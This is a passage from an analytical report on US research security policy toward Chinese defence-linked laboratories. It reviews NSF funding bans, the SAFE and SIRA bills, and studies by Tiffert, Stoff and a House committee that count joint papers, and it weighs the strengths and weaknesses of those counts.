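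For the kind of research that worries Stoff, NSF's announcement matters more than the Defense Department's rules. A month earlier, Stoff told Huard and Szepanski that NSF supplied over 70% of the vulnerable funding in a new study by Stoff and colleagues of American work with Chinese defence laboratories. Stoff said that only the Defense Department and NASA then restricted the research partnerships they funded.

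The bans apply the first chapter's central idea, that the partner's identity should count. Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities accepts that a university should assess the risk in each collaboration. But he told Science, in Brainard's article, that agencies seemed to be shifting to a "blanket mode" in which "it's more about who you publish with" than about the science. The second chapter's case-by-case assessment is closer to Smith's position than to NSF's new one.

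A ban is clear, and it means a university doesn't have to investigate every listed partner itself. But a university that relies on lists will miss any institution the government has not yet added, which once included most of the Seven Sons.

### What Congress has tried

House Republicans wanted to go further with the SAFE Research Act, written by John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP. It would have stopped every federal agency from funding researchers who worked with "hostile foreign entities". The House attached it to its version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill. Universities could have avoided the penalty by ending a connection within 90 days of the act's passage, according to AIP, but they objected strongly to the rest. The Association of American Universities (AAU) said a five-year look back at past connections would be "virtually impossible to implement", and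 that scientists would have to report gifts of any value, conference visits and personal travel.

Congress left the act out of the final defence bill in December 2025, as AAU reported with some relief. In May 2026 Moolenaar proposed a replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA. It would ban the use of federal research money for any collaboration with an institution on a government restricted list, or with a person associated with such an institution. Writing a paper together, sharing data or jointly supervising a student would count as collaboration if it were part of a federally funded project. An agency could waive the ban in a particular case if it told Congress why.

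SIRA relies on existing lists, which partly addresses the complaint that SAFE's definitions were too broad, and it does not apply to past work. But its definition of a collaborator still covers people who may have no connection with weapons, and some of the 14 lists it names have little to do with universities.

Neither bill had become law by 19 October 2026, when Moolenaar was still urging Congress in a press release to pass SIRA (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). The fiscal 2027 defence bill was another possible route. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, so the two chambers had yet to agree on a text.

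### Red lines abroad and a national centre

Some American allies acted sooner against the Seven Sons. Canada, the Netherlands and Denmark have adopted policies that restrict research with those universities and with China's military organisations, Stoff told Huard and Szepanski. Stoff wants all allied countries to adopt the same limits, with some exceptions, because a Chinese laboratory that loses an American partner may find another in Germany or France. An American ban alone would then end an American collaboration without depriving China of much.

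Canada, the Netherlands and Britain also have national contact points where a university can ask for help judging a partner. Stoff proposes something similar for the United States, a National Research Security, Integrity, and Compliance Center. It would set one standard for all the funding agencies, check compliance and advise universities on particular projects. The proposal builds on the report's 2020 recommendation for a government-sponsored body, and goes beyond SECURE, which provides data and advice but leaves the decision to researchers. As of June 2026 the centre was only a proposal, and Stoff did not know which part of government would run or fund it.

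Stoff's reasons for wanting the centre weaken the case for the report's main recommendations. *Global Engagement* asked universities to do most of the vetting, but Stoff now thinks it "unreasonable and unrealistic" to expect every university to understand China's security system and technology strategy. In Stoff's view, even the government lacks this expertise, and most of the few Americans who have it have left government service. A national centre would keep hundreds of universities from competing for the same few specialists, but it would still have to persuade some of those specialists to come back.

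## How was the report received, and what have later studies found?

The Hoover Institution launched *Global Engagement* at a friendly event. After Senator Portman's remarks, Larry Diamond moderated a discussion among the three authors, according to the Hoover Institution's *Global Engagement* (2020) event page. The programme listed no outside critic.

Kate O'Keeffe and Aruna Viswanatha covered the report in the Wall Street Journal the same week, discussing it alongside a 2018 study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a government-backed think tank. That study found that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 military scientists and engineers to study abroad over a decade, sometimes without the host universities knowing.

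The reporters also asked for comment but got few replies, according to *Report Sheds Light On China's Usage Of Military-Linked Researchers*, the reworded repost of their article. The University of Texas at San Antonio said that the researcher had not been affiliated with it since August 2019, which doesn't address whether the work should have gone ahead. Harbin Institute of Technology, Columbia University, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond. In the preceding weeks, China's foreign ministry had dismissed similar accusations from the Trump administration as exaggerated and groundless.

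Some of the coverage overstated the findings. Technology Times, a Pakistani outlet that reprinted the EurAsian Times article, said the Chinese co-authors worked for the PLA's General Armament Department, but Tiffert and Stoff had linked only some of them to it. The outlet also asked why Chinese military academies were sending researchers to the United States, although the survey was about joint papers, not visits.

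John Pomfret, a former Beijing bureau chief of the Washington Post, explained in the same article why such a report could find an audience in 2020. Americans had generally been sympathetic to China's growth because they expected a stronger China to adopt Western values, but Pomfret thought the mood had changed as the Communist Party rejected pluralism, threatened Taiwan and cracked down on dissent in Xinjiang and Hong Kong. Taiwan News highlighted the report's recommendation that Americans share the results of their checks with allies, whose universities had similar partnerships.

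### A closer look at one institute

Tiffert and Stoff's next report, *Eyes Wide Open* (2021), had a better design for finding out what a Chinese partner does with its research. It covered one institute rather than seven universities. The Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Automation (CASIA) works on artificial intelligence, biometrics and neuroscience. Tiffert and Stoff compared the papers CASIA's scientists wrote with foreign co-authors to those they wrote without them. The institute also had dozens of spin-off companies, and they examined five that served surveillance and defence clients in the Chinese state.

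Some of the domestic papers had co-authors or funding from the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, and some appeared in a journal that the ministry publishes. Stoff told Barboza that Tan Tieniu, one of CASIA's founders, partly owned or helped lead at least four companies selling video surveillance, face recognition or iris recognition. The companies' products were in use in Xinjiang. Barboza's publication, The Wire China, asked CASIA and Tan for comment but had received none when it published the interview.

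This is better evidence of harmful use than the 2020 survey offered, because it traces the partner's work to a product and a customer. The Americans' contribution is still unclear. Almost 40% of the papers involved American collaboration in medicine or neuroscience with NIH funding, and Stoff thought that research was probably sound and worth funding. But more than 80% of the NIH-funded papers had a link to CASIA's National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition, whose main mission is computer vision and surveillance. Tiffert said that he and Stoff had documented the diversion of techniques from one field to another. Stoff was more cautious, saying there was "a real risk". The evidence they described to Barboza mostly concerned shared people and laboratories, and they did not trace a particular American technique to a particular camera.

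The dataset included 224 American research institutions, but the report did not name them. Tiffert explained that names would distract from the aim of changing practices, and that with so many institutions involved, the problem had to be systemic. Leaving out the names probably made universities more willing to listen, but it also kept a university from learning from the report whether it had one harmless paper in the dataset or twenty on facial recognition.

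Barboza then asked them about the main objection to this line of work. Many scholars had said that cutting off some of China's best researchers would be a catastrophe, because it would slow science and the United States would eventually fall behind in areas such as AI. Barboza had heard that technology companies, including Google, had the same worry.

Tiffert replied that he was not calling for decoupling. He said researchers should adopt safeguards that fit their own values. China's large datasets, for example, help attract foreign AI researchers, and Tiffert wanted those researchers to ask where the data came from and how it was collected. Otherwise, China could become a place to do research that American ethics rules would forbid at home.

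In other words, Tiffert was asking for one ethical standard in both countries, which is difficult to argue with. But the objection was about the good research the United States would lose by applying that standard, and Tiffert did not say how much that would be or why the loss would be acceptable. His answer also fits *Eyes Wide Open* better than it fits the 2020 report, which in effect did advise decoupling from the Seven Sons.

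### Evidence from the Chinese side

In September 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP applied a similar method to research funded by the Defense Department. Its report *Fox in the Henhouse* counted about 1,400 papers, published between June 2023 and June 2025, that acknowledged the department's support and had Chinese collaborators. In more than 700 of them, the collaborators belonged to what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base.

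The committee's summary connects the papers to more than 300 grants. The Independent put the number at about 700, worth more than $2.5 billion. It also reported that several American universities had ended joint programmes with Chinese universities in recent years, under pressure from Republicans.

"Defence research and industrial base" is a broad category. In a later report on the Energy Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP defines it as including the PLA, the Seven Sons, a second group of seven universities connected with the arms industry, state defence companies, designated defence laboratories, and the police and intelligence services. It also includes the 58 or more universities that SASTIND, the defence industry agency, helps to run. A chemist at one of these universities could therefore count towards the 700 without having worked on a weapon.

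The case studies are more persuasive than the count. The committee obtained documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering that describe a 12-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor who had worked on Defense-funded research. The documents credit the partnership with "leading China to develop new materials and technologies for cutting-edge defense weapons". This is the Chinese side's own account of what it gained, but it should be read with some caution. Anyone describing a project to a government body has a reason to exaggerate its importance, and the documents are only "attributed to" the academy.

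The committee also retold an older case that shows how a joint project might lead to a military product. In 2006 a Duke University laboratory with Air Force funding built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that deflected microwaves. Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student in the laboratory, suggested collaborating with a laboratory in China, and Duke's faculty agreed. By 2009 Liu had published more advanced work with the Chinese laboratory, and he allegedly also gave it proprietary research without Duke's knowledge. In 2018 Chinese state media reported the mass production of related materials for stealth. The joint papers were open and approved, but counting them would not have revealed the alleged transfer.

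### The 45 defence laboratories

The most careful later count is *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* by Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), published by the Center for Research Security & Integrity, an American non-profit. They looked at laboratories instead of whole universities, which addresses one weakness of the 2020 survey. They started with more than 200 Chinese laboratories that they knew or suspected to be defence laboratories, and searched for papers with at least one author at one of them and one in the United States. They left out papers with more than 15 authors, because co-authors on such papers may hardly know each other. Then they checked whether the Chinese state had officially designated each laboratory for defence work.

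That left 45 laboratories and 1,793 papers from January 2019 to July 2025. American federal funding was acknowledged in 313 of the papers. Stoff and colleagues looked up the grant numbers in a government spending database and found that the grants totaled at least $943.5 million.

Some of these partners are very hard to defend. A computational physics laboratory with 62 joint papers belongs to the complex that designs China's nuclear weapons, and its parent institute simulates those weapons. China's main missile design and production facility helps run a welding laboratory at Harbin Institute of Technology that had 102 joint papers. A non-specialist who looked into either laboratory could see the problem.

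The largest partner, the State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy at Central South University, is a less certain case. It accounts for 285 of the papers and 80 of the 313 with federal funding, but Stoff and colleagues found no current official source that calls it a defence laboratory. They included it on their own assessment, for which they had good reasons. For example, its director has worked on research funded by the Central Military Commission and in 2017 briefed a visiting deputy commander of the PLA Air Force. But a quarter of the federally funded papers in a study of *officially* designated laboratories depend on that assessment.

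The University of Tennessee had 88 papers in the dataset, more than any other American institution. Most of its papers with Chinese defence laboratories came from one senior professor's long collaboration with a group at one of those laboratories. A few people can thus account for much of a university's total, and the university could change its figure a great deal by talking to one of them.

The $943.5 million is the full value of every grant that the papers acknowledged, and nobody knows how much of it paid for the joint work. It averages about $3 million for each of the 313 papers. Most of it came from NSF, and many of the NSF grants were for large research centres or shared facilities, such as a national computing network, that support many scientists with no connection to China.

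Stoff and colleagues saw this problem in other cases. They excluded $247 billion in Energy Department contracts for running laboratories, because including them "would be misleading", and an Air Force fellowship programme worth over $69 million, because one paper had credited the whole programme. The same reasoning seems to apply to an NSF computing network. They say their total understates the federal money involved, since some papers don't name their funders and some grants had no public figures. They did undercount the grants, but the total is almost certainly much too high as a measure of what the United States spent on working with these laboratories.

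They call publication data "a crude measure" and say they can't tell whether a collaboration was part of a formal agreement or what resources China contributed. They did not assess whether the research had advanced any technology, and they do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Universities can also fairly object that someone's affiliation on a published paper may not be the one they had when they did the work. The study concludes that NSPM-33's policies failed, but the period it covers begins two years before NSPM-33, and agencies and universities took several more years to put those policies into practice. Many of the papers must therefore come from projects that the rules could not have affected.

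The best reply to this last point is the data from the most recent years. Stoff and colleagues expected a clear decline by 2024 but found only a modest one, with 2025 on course to be similar. This is a reason for concern, though the phrase "continue unabated" in their summary is too strong, given the decline.

One of the study's three authors is also a lead investigator for the House committee, as the study discloses, and the study urges Congress to pass the committee chairman's SAFE Research Act. The House reports and this study therefore aren't independent of each other, though that doesn't make the counts wrong.

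The study was awkward for SECURE, the NSF research security programme that Tiffert helps lead. Six of its 11 universities had at least ten papers with the defence laboratories. Texas A&M University had the most, with 49, and is part of the university system that employed Gamache, Tiffert's co-author on managing these risks. On 10 March 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, alleged in a letter that several recipients of SECURE grants had done research with PLA-linked scholars, according to *Recipients of Federal Research Security Funding Partnered With Chinese Military Universities* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. This is not quite hypocrisy, because a research security office doesn't choose a professor's co-authors. But if the universities that advise others haven't solved the problem, the rest probably haven't either.

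### Why the counts don't make a trend

The table shows why these numbers, starting with Hoover's 254, are not evidence that the problem has grown sharply.

| Count | Period | American side | Chinese side | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Engagement* | January 2013 to March 2019 | Universities and government laboratories | The Seven Sons | 254 |
| Stoff's figures for Congress | January 2019 to January 2025 | Any institution | Any institution in the military or supporting defence research | About 27,000 |
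| House Select Committee on the CCP | June 2023 to June 2025 | Research acknowledging Defense Department support | Any institution | About 1,400, over 700 of them with defence-linked partners |
| Stoff and colleagues | January 2019 to July 2025 | Any institution | 45 defence laboratories | 1,793, of which 313 credit federal funds |

Stoff produced both counts, 27,000 and 1,793, for almost the same years. The first is 15 times as large because it includes many more Chinese institutions. The sources also differ, since the Hoover report drew its papers from a Chinese state-backed database and the 2026 study used Dimensions, an international one. Measuring a trend would require counting the same thing in the same source every year.

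Caroline Wagner's *The Securitization of Science* comes closer to that, with eight years of data on China's co-authorship with all foreign countries in 27 fields. Co-authorship fell after 2018, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points in sensitive fields such as physics and materials science, compared with 8 to 24 points in nursing and dentistry. That is roughly the opposite of what governments would have wanted if they hoped to discourage only work with military uses. The figures aren't specific to the United States, but they are consistent with the small decline that Stoff and colleagues found in a dataset with a lot of materials science.

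In August 2026 the House committee reported another count, of more than 140 papers that Harvard researchers wrote with the Seven Sons, according to Salinas's article in the conservative Daily Wire, *Ivy League Elite Quietly Collaborated With China's Top Defense Universities*. Without Harvard's total number of papers for the same years, it is hard to know whether 140 is a lot.

### Better judgement or fixed limits

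Tiffert and Stoff have since emphasized different parts of the 2020 report. In *China & the US*, a short video for a Hoover education site, Tiffert (2024) argues against broad restrictions on working with China. He wants specialists who study Chinese partners full time, and good data on who those partners are and how they will use the research. He also wants the United States to be more welcoming to foreign scientists so that more of them stay, and warns that failing to welcome them would isolate the country and weaken its security.

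Stoff's position has changed more. In 2022 Stoff told Barboza, "We shouldn't wait and rely on the U.S. government" to list what is and isn't allowed, and proposed that institutions share the work of checking partners. By 2026 Stoff wanted such a list. It would rule out, by default, any Chinese institution or department that is part of the military, belongs to a state defence company or has an official defence designation. Stoff and colleagues argue that if any risk is unacceptable, working with a defence laboratory is.

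The two positions are compatible. A university could refuse to work with a nuclear weapons institute and still judge a battery project on its merits. According to the Journal, the 2020 report recommended both careful vetting and a shared list of partners that American institutions would not work with. The disagreement is about how long the list should be and how far to trust universities' judgment on partners that aren't on it.

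Both approaches depend on finding out what a Chinese institution really does, and this is getting harder. China has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic papers, according to the House committee. Tiffert and Gamache now edit a series of advisories for American researchers. The first, the Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem on Innovation and Security* (2025), lists "greater secrecy and obfuscation" among the changes in Chinese science. In 2019 the powder metallurgy laboratory still said on its website that it supplied materials for "strategic weapons". The current version of the site omits this, and the page on the laboratory's organisational structure was blank when Stoff and colleagues looked at it.
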